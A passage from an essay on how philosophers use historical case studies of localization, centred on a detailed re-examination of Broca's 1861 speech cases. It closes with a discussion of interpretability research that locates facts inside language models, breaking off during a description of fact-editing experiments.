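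One of Burian's own examples concerns localization in a more literal sense. In 1927 the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet began investigating where DNA and RNA occur in embryos and cells. He had almost no theory to guide him, and orthodox opinion held that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals. By 1940 he had a technique using an enzyme that attacks RNA but not DNA, which let him stain the two differently in successive thin slices and estimate the amount of each. In many embryos RNA declined as DNA increased, and he supposed at first that cells made DNA out of RNA. By 1952 he had strong evidence that DNA stays in the nucleus, that most RNA is outside it, and that proteins seem to form on ribosomes, which contain much of that RNA.

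Burian calls this exploratory experimentation and says that the usual philosophical accounts, in which experiments test or support hypotheses, have no place for it. One good case is enough to make that point, because it only has to show that such work exists. The case also fits poorly with the view that researchers begin with a function and look for the part that performs it, since Brachet located the substance before he knew what it did. But Burian's sketch is unclear about how Brachet proceeded. It says that Brachet had identified RNA as a key participant in protein synthesis by 1938, yet it traces his "first hypothesis", that RNA is a precursor of DNA, to the technique of 1940. These dates would need to be sorted out to establish whether the location suggested the function.

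Burian's other main example is the collaboration between François Jacob and Jacques Monod on how bacteria control the production of an enzyme. Jacob knew how to transfer genes between bacteria and Monod knew the enzyme's chemistry, and they disagreed about whether other substances act directly on DNA. An experiment that needed both men's tools settled this in Jacob's favour. Jacob later listed other famous pairs in early molecular biology, and Burian points out that these pairs also typically came from different disciplines. He says they succeeded because their different tools could pin down the same objects. That may be true, but Jacob's list leaves out any mixed pairs who failed, so it cannot show that mixing disciplines helps. The same caution applies to a book of localization episodes if its authors chose the episodes because someone eventually found the mechanism.

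### Episodes and concepts

Hasok Chang avoids the problem of generalizing by using history to improve philosophical concepts. Bolinska and Martin, in *Negotiating History*, explain that he prefers the word "episode" to "case". An episode of *The Simpsons* is a concrete instance of the show's general idea, not a sample from which viewers infer it. Philosophers can use historical episodes in a similar way, then go back to the history with their improved concepts.

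Johnson's experiment with citric acid on 7 June 1937 is useful as a concrete instance of testing a system's organization. Krebs's earlier search for a pathway that was connected but not cyclic helps to separate two senses of "integrated". Neither point depends on how often such episodes occur. A well-designed imaginary experiment could illustrate the same distinctions, but a real one also shows that the concept applies to something a scientist did, provided the history is accurate.

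### Rival stories about the same events

The Edinburgh phrenology dispute raises a different difficulty, since two competent historians disagreed about what would explain it. In *Pluralism in Historiography*, Kinzel asks whether anyone can decide between rival studies of the same episode. In another paper, which Bolinska and Martin discuss, she traces the disagreement between Shapin and Cantor to their standards of explanation. Shapin thought the sociological facts were enough to explain why people took different positions, but Cantor also wanted to know how those facts had influenced individual beliefs. Kinzel argues that choosing between the standards already requires a theory, so neither history can be a neutral test of philosophical theories, although she allows case studies a limited role as evidence.

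Bolinska and Martin reply that people can argue about the standards too, and often do. A historian might show, for example, that purely intellectual factors do not explain how an episode turned out. The phrenology case partly supports them, because Hamilton's insecure position as a Whig counts against a simple story about the establishment defending itself, whichever standard of explanation one prefers.

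Historical research can also contradict the historian's expectations. Kuhn wrote that data must be allowed to "react back on expectations", and this happened to Holmes when he looked for the source of Krebs's insight into cycles. Holmes had dated notebooks that did not depend on the story he meant to tell. A philosopher who works from a review article has fewer chances to find evidence that contradicts what they expected.

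### Choosing cases on purpose

In *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz answer Pitt by asking philosophers to state how they select their cases. Scholl and Räz's *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science* distinguishes cases by purpose. A paradigm case is typical of some practice, perhaps because other scientists imitated it, as they did Robert Boyle's experiments with the air pump. A hard case looks especially difficult for the thesis being tested. The eye is a harder case for Darwin's theory than the giraffe's neck, so explaining it supports the theory more strongly.

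Cell metabolism could be a hard test of decomposition and localization, because so many of the cell's processes affect one another. It would be impressive if biochemists came to understand it by first treating those processes as separate. But Bechtel and Richardson can count both successful localizations and instructive failures in the strategy's favour, so metabolism is a real test only if they say in advance what would count against their thesis. One candidate for such counterevidence is an investigator who learned about the organization from an unexpected source rather than from the failure of a simpler model, which is roughly what happened to Krebs.

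Bolinska and Martin propose a stricter condition, that a case can serve as evidence on a question only if its outcome depended on the factors the question is about. They illustrate this with Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919, which supported Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. Eddington and his colleague Frank Dyson discarded part of the data. Some historians suspect that Eddington, a pacifist who wanted to restore scientific ties with Germany, would have announced the same result whatever the photographs showed. If so, the episode is useless for learning how evidence should affect theories. More recent studies argue that the astronomers had good methodological reasons for discarding the data, which would make the episode useful for that purpose.

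By this test, the rejection of phrenology is a poor case for learning how scientists respond to a failed localization, because Flourens's philosophy would probably have led him to reject Gall's organs even if some of his experiments had turned out differently. Gall's collecting is a better case for learning how a method can keep its user from noticing failure. Bolinska and Martin likewise say that a case is suitable only for a particular purpose, and that Soviet biology under Lysenko may show a good deal about ideology but nothing about good practice.

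They also insist that philosophers settle definitions before checking which ones support their position. In their example, scientists' descriptions of the electron changed a great deal, and whether the scientists were talking about the same thing throughout depends on a theory of how words refer. A philosopher should choose that theory on independent grounds. She should likewise decide whether a cyclic pathway is enough to make a system integrated before she counts the Krebs case for or against anyone's view.

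### Which way the errors run

If mistakes in case histories were random, a large collection of them might still be trustworthy. Suppose that in 40 of 100 episodes the failure of a simple localization prompted the next model. Careless authors might miss ten of these and wrongly include ten others, and their total would still be 40. Authors who tidy their stories tend to make mistakes in one direction. If they turn 15 of the remaining 60 episodes into examples of the pattern, and never do the reverse, they will count 55. Studying 1,000 episodes in the same way would give the same wrong proportion. (The numbers are invented.)

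Douglas Allchin found errors of this lopsided kind in science education. In *Scientific Myth-Conceptions* (2003), he compares popular accounts of five scientists with historians' versions and finds that the popular ones share the form of a myth, with heroic scientists and inflated drama. Textbooks present Gregor Mendel's choice of seven pairs of traits in peas as perfect planning, but he investigated 22 and set aside those with confusing results. They also credit him with a law of independent assortment that he never formally stated.

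The usual story of Bernard Kettlewell's work on peppered moths is similarly simplified. In it, a dark form survives better in polluted woods and a pale form survives better in clean woods. This leaves out an intermediate form that Kettlewell recorded, which made up 40% or more of the moths in some places. He also published the results from the polluted woods first, without mentioning any comparison. He added the clean woods after ornithologists and others had criticized the study, so the design praised in textbooks was partly assembled later.

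Every history leaves things out, so Allchin does not think that selection alone produces myths. He is concerned that the omissions in his five examples all make science look simpler and scientists more far-sighted. But he picked those examples himself to exhibit a pattern, a limit of his evidence that Pitt would notice. Most of them are also classroom stories, and philosophers may be more careful.

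But philosophers' stock examples have some of the same faults. Bolinska and Martin (2021), in *The tragedy of the canon*, describe a favourite story from optics. In 1817 the French Academy announced a prize for an essay on diffraction, and Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered with a wave theory of light. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed that light consists of particles, calculated that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, and the wave theory prevailed.

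The philosopher John Worrall examined the sources in 1989 and found a less dramatic story. Fresnel had one competitor, who was mediocre. The judges who believed that light was made of particles continued to believe it for some time, and the committee was most impressed by how simply Fresnel explained diffraction at a straight edge, which was already well known. The historian Stephen Brush later examined a range of other cases and also found little evidence that successful new predictions were what persuaded scientists.

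Bolinska and Martin suggest why this happens. Philosophers once used history mainly to illustrate points they had established by other means, and vivid stories suited that purpose. They later began to use history as evidence but kept many of the same stories. Early examples also get repeated because they are well known, and famous scientists get more attention. Closer study does not always undermine the lesson, as the recent work on Eddington shows. But when a philosopher chose a story because it made a point neatly, corrections are more likely to make it less neat.

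### What participants remember

Interviewing the scientists involved does not reliably correct a tidy story. In 1979 and 1980 Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists who worked on oxidative phosphorylation, the process that Slater and Mitchell disagreed about. The 34 were about half of the British and American researchers who had published more than occasionally on the subject, and the interviews usually lasted two and a half to three hours. In *A possible history of the field*, a chapter of the resulting book, they recount the dispute largely in the biochemists' own words.

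The biochemists disagreed about why American laboratories kept looking for the chemical intermediate in the 1960s. One said that the theory had led to masterful analyses, so these researchers had no grounds for abandoning it, though he added that their careers were based on it. Another remembered established scientists who were desperate for a breakthrough and looked for shortcuts, and he compared them to poker players with all their money in the pot. Bechtel and Richardson want to know how researchers respond when they can't find the part they are looking for. In this case, the researchers' persistence was mostly reasonable on the first account, but on the second they were unable to learn from failure.

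Gilbert and Mulkay call the coherence of their own chapter "a fragile construction", which they achieved by suppressing most of the variation between accounts. They settled conflicts by asking what was most likely or easiest to understand, and they suspect that most other studies of science do the same. This is a problem for historians as well as philosophers, because someone who already thinks scientists are reasonable will find the first biochemist more believable.

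In the interviews, the scientists were recalling motives and moods from well over a decade earlier, which are much harder to check than the order of experiments. The interviews therefore do not show that every fact about the past is equally uncertain.

### Sampling episodes

Random sampling is the obvious remedy for biased selection of cases. Schummer, in *Evidence-based History and Philosophy of Science*, accuses Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos of each choosing favourable episodes and interpreting them very liberally. He recommends turning philosophers' ideas into categories that researchers can apply by a fixed procedure, then drawing random samples from the history of science for statistical analysis. Brush's work on prediction partly meets this standard because it covers physics, astronomy, chemistry and biology. But his cases were not a random sample, and he noted that most of the examples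 people have studied involve revolutionary change rather than everyday research.

A test of decomposition and localization could begin with a list compiled without the thesis in mind, such as every biological function discussed in a particular review journal over twenty years. Unlike Jacob's list of successful pairs, it should include functions whose mechanism nobody found. Researchers would choose episodes from the list by a rule fixed beforehand. Historians who did not know the hypothesis would then write a chronology of each episode from dated records. Two coders, also unaware of the hypothesis, would independently record what kind of model came first, whether there was evidence against it before the next one appeared, and what reasons scientists gave at the time.

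The test would also need to compare episodes where a simple localization had failed with other episodes. Suppose researchers turned to a complex model in 60% of the episodes with a failure. This would be much weaker evidence that failure prompts complexity if they did so in 60% of the other episodes too.

Such a study would take a lot of work and lose detail. Holmes needed two volumes to cover part of one scientist's career, and nobody will write at that length about each of fifty episodes. Short chronologies can establish the order of events more easily than the reasons for them, so the test would detect errors about dates more reliably than errors about motives.

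The philosopher Jutta Schickore has a more basic objection to testing philosophical claims against history in this way. According to Bolinska and Martin, she thinks scholars start with provisional concepts and judgements about cases, and adjust each to the other until they fit. Fixing the categories at the start could preserve a bad definition of "integrated system" through the whole study. Statisticians usually solve this problem by adjusting the categories on one set of data and testing on another. Bechtel and Richardson's own episodes would be suitable for adjusting the categories but not for the test, because the categories came partly from them.

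## Broca in 1861 and how much of the usual account survives

Without a test like that, one can still take a single well-documented episode and check whether correcting the history changes the philosophical claim based on it. Paul Broca's work on speech is a good choice because the proceedings of the meetings he attended, his own long paper, and the brains of his first two patients all survive.

Popular versions of the story are short. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Discovering the Identity of a 150-Year-Old Patient*, Broca thinks that a particular part of the left frontal lobe controls language, and he proves it by finding damage there in a patient who could not speak. Textbooks say more about the evidence and continue the story. W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived* goes on to Carl Wernicke, who in 1874 described patients with damage to the left temporal lobe who spoke fluently but understood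 little. Wernicke explained language as the work of several connected areas. The story looks like Bechtel and Richardson's common route, and Bechtel has used it as an example of that route. The historians who corrected the story were not writing against him, so any objection to his use of it has to be inferred from their work.

### An argument about brain size

Broca was a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital and secretary of the Society of Anthropology of Paris, which he had helped to found in 1859. *Re-examining Paul Broca's initial presentation of M. Leborgne* (Lorch, 2011) traces the Society's discussions from January to June 1861 through its published bulletin. Members spent much of that time on race and the measurement of skulls. On 21 February the anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet discussed an unusually large skull from Mexico and argued that brain volume is unrelated to intelligence. Broca,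 who believed the two were related, replied at once.

The physician Ernest Auburtin, a new member, then turned the discussion to localization. He accused Gratiolet of upholding Flourens's doctrine that the cortex works as a unit. He countered with a patient of his own who had lost his speech without any paralysis, and whose autopsy showed bleeding only in the anterior (frontal) lobes. Auburtin was defending the views of his father-in-law, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, who had studied under Gall and argued since 1825 that speech depends on these lobes. According to W. W. Norton, Bouillaud had offered 500 francs to anyone who could show him severe frontal damage without a speech disorder.

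A month later Broca gave a long paper on brain size and intelligence, and touched on localization towards the end. He thought the lobes were distinct organs with distinct functions, but left open whether the same was true of individual convolutions, the folds of the brain's surface. On 4 April Auburtin returned with more cases. He described a living patient at the hospice for Incurables who had lost his speech, and said he would give up Bouillaud's doctrine if an autopsy when the patient died did not show damage wholly or mainly in the frontal lobes.

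This was a real risk, but he had protected himself against the opposite case, in which a patient with frontal damage could still speak. Broca, summarizing the exchange in a paper that August, explains that Auburtin took loss of speech as a sure sign of frontal damage but did not claim that frontal damage always causes loss of speech. His opponents had patients who talked until their last day despite deep frontal injuries. Auburtin answered that such patients would count against him only if the injury had destroyed all the frontal convolutions on both sides. Hardly anyone could survive that in a condition to be tested, so Bouillaud was unlikely to lose his 500 francs.

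Lorch concludes that the context of Broca's observations had "nothing to do with considerations about the language faculty per se". This is right about the wider debate, whose participants returned to brain size whenever they could, but it goes too far about Broca's case. Auburtin had twice proposed speech as the test of localization, and Broca deliberately carried out that test.

### Leborgne

On 11 April, a week after Auburtin's challenge, a man named Leborgne arrived on Broca's ward with a gangrenous infection of the right leg. He answered every question with the syllable "tan", usually said twice, though he could also swear when angry. Broca asked the staff, the other patients and Leborgne's family about his history. Leborgne had suffered from epilepsy since his youth, had lost his speech at thirty, and had lived at Bicêtre for the 21 years since. He was otherwise healthy for the first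 ten years, but then his right arm weakened, and later his right leg, until he could no longer leave his bed.

Broca wanted to know how much Leborgne understood. When Broca asked how long he had been at Bicêtre, Leborgne opened his hand four times and held up one more finger, which makes 21. Leborgne could also tell the time from a watch. But he failed to answer some questions that a person of ordinary intelligence could have answered by gesture, and he claimed to have children when he had none. Broca concluded that Leborgne's intelligence had suffered, though it was still far greater than speech requires.

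Before Leborgne died, Broca invited Auburtin to examine him and commit to a prediction. Auburtin said the damage must have begun in one of the frontal lobes. Leborgne died on the morning of 17 April. Broca did the autopsy a day later and showed the brain to the Society within hours.

The members' response was muted. Gratiolet spoke next, resumed his discussion of brain volume, and mentioned Auburtin's view of speech but not the brain they had just seen. On 2 May Broca reminded them of the case, but Lorch finds no further presentation on the subject in the months she covers. In *Paul Broca's historic cases*, however, Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues write that the finding "was met with enthusiasm". Lorch has the better evidence for the spring of 1861. She warns that Broca, as secretary, wrote the Society's record himself and may have slanted it, but if he was promoting his own discovery,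 he would hardly have left out an enthusiastic response.

In his paper, Broca does mention one lively reaction, at the meeting of physicians where he first showed the brain. Many of them protested that the frontal lobes were nearly healthy and the damage lay behind them, which contradicted Bouillaud. Broca replied that they were used to studying the brain from underneath, where the frontal lobe looks less than half as long as it does from the side. So whether the case confirmed Bouillaud's doctrine depended on where one thought the frontal lobe ended.

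### From a cavity to a convolution

Leborgne's brain had a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere. Broca's list of the missing tissue included a convolution of the temporal lobe, the insula (an area of cortex hidden between the frontal and temporal lobes), part of the corpus striatum deeper in the brain, and the rear halves of the second and third frontal convolutions. The damage was too extensive for anyone to locate a speech centre directly from it.

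Broca therefore tried to work out where the disease had started. About three-quarters of the cavity lay in the frontal lobe, and the surrounding tissue was nearly liquid on the frontal side but fairly firm on the temporal side. About half of the lost tissue came from the third frontal convolution. He inferred that the softening had probably begun there and spread.

Broca then matched the anatomy to the patient's history. He believed that convolutions have no motor function, so he took the corpus striatum to be the only damaged organ that could have caused the paralysis. Because Leborgne had lost only his speech for ten years, Broca inferred that the disease had been confined to the frontal lobe during that time and that the paralysis began when it reached the corpus striatum.

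This reasoning is careful, but it does not rule out damage to the insula. Ten years without paralysis suggest that the corpus striatum was still healthy. But the insula consists of small convolutions, which on Broca's own assumption the disease could have destroyed without causing paralysis. The loss of speech might therefore have come partly from the insula.

Broca thought it "extremely probable", though not definitively shown, that the faculty of articulate language depends on the frontal lobes. He wrote that it was much more difficult to say whether it depends on a single convolution. Leborgne's disease had probably begun in the third frontal convolution, so the faculty might reside there or in the second, but one case could not settle it. Broca was firmer in rejecting the view of Gall's followers, who had placed language at the front, above the eyes, because most of Leborgne's damage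 was much further back. W. W. Norton describes the centre of the damage as very close to Gall's organ of verbal memory, which is nearly the opposite of what Broca concluded.

### What Leborgne had lost

Broca spent the first part of his paper on the patients' symptoms, because he thought an analysis of functions "must necessarily precede" any search for their organs. He defined a general faculty of language as the ability to keep a constant relation between an idea and a sign, whether a word, a gesture or a written mark. A person who lost this ability would lose every kind of language. People also need organs to receive signs, such as the ear, and muscles to produce them.

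The patients who interested Broca seemed to have all of these. They understood speech and could move their tongues freely, and those who were literate and could use their hands could write down their thoughts. They had lost only the ability to coordinate the movements that make up words. Broca called the condition aphemia, but Armand Trousseau's term "aphasia" soon replaced it. Broca was unsure whether the patients had lost a memory for movements, which small children lack when they understand speech but cannot yet produce it, or a kind of muscular coordination. He thought a loss of memory more likely but would not commit himself on the symptoms alone.

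Leborgne fits this description less well than the story suggests. Writing is the best evidence that a speechless patient still has language, but Leborgne's right hand was paralysed by the time Broca met him. He could use it for his first ten years at Bicêtre, yet Broca's history of that period mentions only gestures. The absence of writing from this history would be unremarkable if Leborgne was illiterate, as people often said. *Glimpsed at last* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that the historian Cezary Domanski, who traced him in French archives, rejects the idea that he was uneducated. Louis Victor Leborgne was a schoolteacher's son from Moret-sur-Loing who made wooden forms for shoemakers.

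Domanski draws no conclusion about the brain from this, but it could be evidence that Leborgne lost more than articulate speech. If he could write before his illness, someone might have noticed him writing afterwards, and there is no report of it. The argument is weak, because a schoolteacher's son could still have been a poor writer and the hospital staff may not have offered him a pen. Domanski's other suggestion, that "tan" recalled the tanneries of Moret, is irrelevant to where speech is located.

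### Lelong, the left hemisphere and Dax

Broca complained that earlier reports were useless for his question because they gave the position of the damage in centimetres and did not name the convolution. In November 1861 he presented a better case, Lelong, a man of 84 who had been left with five words after a stroke: the French for "yes", "no" and "always", a mispronounced "three" that he used for every number, and part of his own name. Broca reported that the damage occupied "exactly the same seat" as Leborgne's, and he now wrote that the third frontal convolution, and perhaps the second, seemed indispensable to articulate language. Pearce quotes him describing the damage as deep but "accurately circumscribed".

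This claim was stronger than the one Broca had made in August, and the second patient was a good reason for it, since a small area of damage narrows the possible locations much more than a large one. But Lelong had lived in the hospital for eight years before his stroke because of dementia, so his case could hardly show that speech can disappear while intelligence remains intact.

Broca linked speech to the left hemisphere only later. Leborgne's damage was on the left, and the title of Broca's April talk mentions this, but only as a fact about one patient. As more cases reached him, Broca noticed that most had damage on the same side, and he published the general claim in 1865. Reference works often date this claim to 1861. A standard medical bibliography by Garrison, Morton and Norman credits the 1861 paper with placing the centre of speech in the third *left* frontal convolution. Bechtel,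 in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, also dates the left-sided region to 1861, though he correctly says that Broca localized articulate speech and not language as a whole.

Dronkers and colleagues write that Marc Dax may have suggested a connection between speech and the left side of the brain before Broca did. Dax died in 1837, before Leborgne lost his speech, so he cannot have got the idea from Broca's patients. If Dax did suggest it, Broca was not the first, but Broca's cases are still evidence for the connection.

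Other doctors quickly reported cases for and against. In 1863 Parrot published one whose title describes complete wasting of the insula and the third frontal convolution with speech preserved. After 1865, a case like this counted against Broca only if the damage was on the left. By 1870 there were enough reports for two critical reviews, one British and one American. Lorch says neither reviewer found the evidence convincing.

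### Politics and race

Harrington asks how Broca persuaded anyone when he had only a handful of mostly elderly patients with several illnesses each, and autopsies that needed a good deal of interpretation. His critics had counterexamples that looked clearer. She therefore looks outside the clinic for an explanation.

Part of her answer is political. Republicanism was growing in France, the Church was on the defensive, and localization seemed to favour a materialist view of the mind. The neurologist Pierre Marie later recalled that for a time "faith in localization was made part of the Republican credo" among students. Lorch, drawing on Stephen Jacyna's work on the Second Empire, describes the period similarly and notes that Gratiolet ended his speech on 18 April by affirming his belief in the soul. Marie was not impartial, however. He recalled the students' enthusiasm in a critical history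 of Broca's doctrine, and in the same year, 1906, he argued that the third left frontal convolution plays no special part in language. His recollection also concerns why the idea spread, not how Broca reached it.

Harrington also suggests that racial anthropology made the frontal lobes an attractive place to look. Many anthropologists held that white Europeans had more developed frontal regions, so Broca might have expected to find a faculty as admired as language there. Broca's paper supports the premise. He writes that the frontal convolutions were nearly established as the seat of judgement and abstraction, and gives the comparison of human races as one of his grounds. The racial comparison was bad science, and it made a frontal location seem more plausible to him than it should have.

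The racial theory explains less about where Broca finally located speech. Bouillaud had already placed it in the frontal lobes in 1825, long before the Society existed, and nothing about race pointed to the back of the third convolution. Gratiolet shared much of the theory with Broca, classifying human groups as "frontal", "parietal" and "occipital" races, yet he rejected localization altogether.

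Francis Schiller's biography of Broca, which Lorch uses, also suggests that the work on speech was less central to Broca's career than its later fame implies. In the 1860s he was better known for his work on Cro-Magnon remains, and his papers on speech are a tiny fraction of his roughly 500 publications. He may have revised his views so freely partly because he was not defending a lifelong theory of language.

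### The brains in the scanner

Broca decided not to slice the two brains and gave them to a museum in Paris. Researchers first scanned Leborgne's in the late 1970s, and in 2007 Dronkers and colleagues published high-resolution magnetic resonance images of both. The team had Leborgne's whole brain but only the left hemisphere of Lelong's. Two neuroanatomists independently identified the main grooves on the surface so the team could tell which structures the damage had reached.

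The damage in Leborgne's brain extended far beyond the frontal surface. The insula and the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a long bundle of fibres connecting the front and back of the brain, were completely gone. The temporal and parietal lobes and the structures below the cortex were also damaged, and in places the left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right. The team found the right hemisphere unaffected, whereas Broca had described shrinkage on both sides.

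The damage to Lelong's brain was much smaller. It affected the rear part of what neuroscientists now call Broca's area and spared the rest. His insula had shrunk but had no lesion. The same fibre bundle was damaged, though only in small areas.

Leborgne's frontal damage was worst in the middle third of the third frontal convolution, further forward than Lelong's. Broca therefore exaggerated when he said the two lesions had "exactly the same seat", although both men had damage towards the rear of that convolution. Modern definitions of Broca's area are narrower than the region he had in mind.

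Dronkers and colleagues suspect that damage to the fibre bundle contributed to both men's loss of speech. Patients with damage confined to Broca's area are often mute or have distorted speech at first, but they usually improve within weeks, whereas Leborgne said "tan" for 21 years. In their 2015 paper *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues returned to the case and concluded that language depends on several regions working together. According to The Psychologist, they urged caution because their work involved some large generalizations.

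The scans are better evidence about Broca's conclusion than about his reasoning. They show Leborgne's brain as it was at his death, but Broca's argument was about where the disease had begun two decades earlier, and images of the final damage cannot establish the order in which it occurred. Lelong's case is more informative here because he lost his speech after a stroke, so Broca did not have to reconstruct the course of a slow disease.

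Dronkers and colleagues also say, too generously, that Broca had no reason to suspect other areas. His own list of destroyed parts included the insula and the corpus striatum, and Lorch reports that Broca later considered whether both might be involved. His decision to preserve the brain was good for posterity, but it meant that he named a convolution without examining most of what lay beneath it.

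### The account claim by claim

| Claim in the usual account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broca was the first to connect loss of speech with frontal damage | False | Bouillaud had done so in 1825, and Auburtin described an autopsy to the Society two months before Broca did |
| His colleagues recognized a great discovery in April 1861 | False, on the surviving record | They went back to brain size |
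| Leborgne lost only his speech | Simplified | This may hold for the first ten years, but paralysis and a decline in intelligence followed |
| He had damage to the left frontal lobe | Supported | Broca's autopsy and the scans agree |
| His damage was confined to one area | False | Broca himself listed several other parts |
| One brain proved the localization | False | Broca thought the lobe extremely probable and the convolution only possible |
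| Broca linked speech to the left hemisphere in 1861 | False | He made the general claim in 1865 |
| Broca's area is the centre of language | False | He localized articulate speech, and other regions contribute even to that |
| Wernicke added a second region in 1874 | Supported | His patients had a different disorder and damage in a different place |

### A simple localization of what?

Several of these errors don't affect Bechtel's use of the story, which doesn't depend on who spoke first or whether anyone applauded. Correcting the date of Broca's claim about the left hemisphere from 1861 to 1865 still places it well before Wernicke. But the mistaken claim that Broca localized language harms his use of the story.

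Broca divided language into a general faculty, the means of receiving signs and the means of producing them. He then looked for the seat of one special faculty on the producing side, rather than of language as a whole. Auburtin had also distinguished the organs of speech from the brain's control over them. Decomposition therefore came before localization, the reverse of the order in the usual account.

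Broca did propose a simple localization of articulate speech, cautiously in August and more confidently in November. But Wernicke gave a separate region to a different capacity, the understanding of words, rather than dividing articulate speech. He also treated Broca's region as a store of memories for the movements of speech, which is close to the first of Broca's two suggestions. Broca's scheme already had room for a second part, so Wernicke did not need Broca's localization to fail before adding one. Meanwhile, Broca was still dividing language himself. *A key text in the history of acquired language disorders* recounts that in 1869 he described language as a complex function with four elements and distinguished several forms of aphasia.

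There are two better examples of a simple localization that researchers later divided, and the first predates Broca. Gall had assigned the memory for words to a single organ behind the eyes, and Broca credits Bouillaud with abandoning the idea that language is a simple faculty with one organ. Bouillaud separated articulate speech from language in general and placed speech somewhere in the frontal lobes. He therefore divided Gall's faculty, although he localized only one part of it.

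The second is much later and fits the scheme more closely. If Broca's area were enough to explain articulate speech, losing it should silence a patient permanently. Researchers found that damage confined to the area usually has milder or temporary effects, and began to study what the insula and the connecting fibres contribute. Here evidence against a simple localization did lead to a search for further parts, but this took more than a century and happened long after Wernicke.

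The history also supports Bechtel and Richardson's idea of choice points. Before he described Leborgne's brain, Broca set out what different findings would mean. If aphemia could follow damage to any convolution, the faculty was not localized. If the damage always included the same convolution, that convolution was its seat. If the damage always fell in the same lobe but in different convolutions, faculties belonged to regions and not to single convolutions. A philosopher might attribute similar options to Broca in retrospect, but he published these himself when he had only one brain as evidence.

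## Which lessons for neural networks depend on accurate history

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a problem rather like Broca's. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, with connection strengths set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The network's makers can look up all of these strengths, called weights or parameters, but they usually don't know what the parts of the network do. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and operations. Some writers on interpretability have turned to *Discovering Complexity*, or to the early history of brain science, for help.

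### Borrowed concepts and borrowed stories

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) make the most direct use of Bechtel and Richardson. They argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, and they cite the 1993 book for decomposition and localization. But their main example is a network, InceptionV1, which classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues wanted to know how it detects curves. They worked out what individual units respond to, sorted the units into families, and followed the connections back to the input. This gave them a circuit, or connected group of units, with about 50,000 parameters across five layers. One of them then set the weights of another network by hand to the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This is good evidence that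 decomposition can work in a network, and it doesn't depend on the accuracy of any historical episode in the book.

Kästner and Crook appeal to history once, in reply to critics who worry that people lack the concepts to describe what networks have learned. They argue that "the entire history of the life sciences" is evidence of our ability to characterize unfamiliar and complex domains, and cite Bechtel and Richardson's book. The book is weak evidence for this because most of its episodes end with a known mechanism, so readers learn little about how often biologists failed. However, Kästner and Crook conclude only that the approach is worth attempting, and a few real successes are enough to support that.

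Other philosophers borrow only the concepts, so their arguments don't depend on what anyone did in the nineteenth century. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the two strategies from the book's 2010 edition to the same curve circuit and to work at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 "features", patterns of activity that each respond to one kind of text, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use philosophers' accounts of mechanisms to question whether a network has a single true decomposition.

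*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) is one of a few papers that borrow a story from the history of localization. It proposes using the effects of strokes as an outside check on which parts of a language model are essential. It says that mapping symptoms to brain damage has been the "gold standard" for causal claims "for well over a century", and cites Broca's 1861 paper and Wernicke's 1874 paper. This is wrong about the early years, when Broca's colleagues went back to discussing brain size and reviewers remained unconvinced. But the mistake hardly weakens the proposal, which relies on lesion mapping being reliable now.

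*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes a way to imitate aphasia by damaging selected components of a language model. It starts from the classic contrast between Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The paper presents this contrast as strong evidence that the brain handles grammar and meaning separately. Broca's first patients cannot support that conclusion, because a man who says only "tan" has no grammar to examine. But the paper cites later clinical work for the contrast, so its argument depends on that work rather than on what happened in 1861.

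Nobody seems to have compared the history in these papers with historians' findings. The comparison below is therefore an inference, and neither the historians nor the interpretability researchers have endorsed it. It begins with an experiment that doesn't use history, because without that baseline we couldn't see what history might add.

### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It breaks a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates an internal state for every token, using an attention part that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately.

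In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked which of these parts a model uses to recall a fact. In their method, causal tracing, they first give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", 0.923 in one example. They then run the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but replace the model's internal state at one point with the state from the first run. If the probability recovers, the restored state was carrying information about the fact.

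For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and correct answer $o$, the effect of restoring the state $v$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

Dividing this by the total drop the noise caused gives a fraction. If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the fraction would be $0.499/0.922$, or about 54%. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

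Meng and colleagues found the decisive states in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. To confirm this, they wrote ROME, a procedure that makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If the facts are in the middle layers, edits should work best there. On average, edits aimed at the last subject token in the middle layers did carry over best to other wordings and do the least damage to other facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* presents this as evidence of an accurate understanding of both where and how the model stores facts.

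An average can hide what happens with individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, already completed correctly, and edited each fact at nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

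$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}.$$

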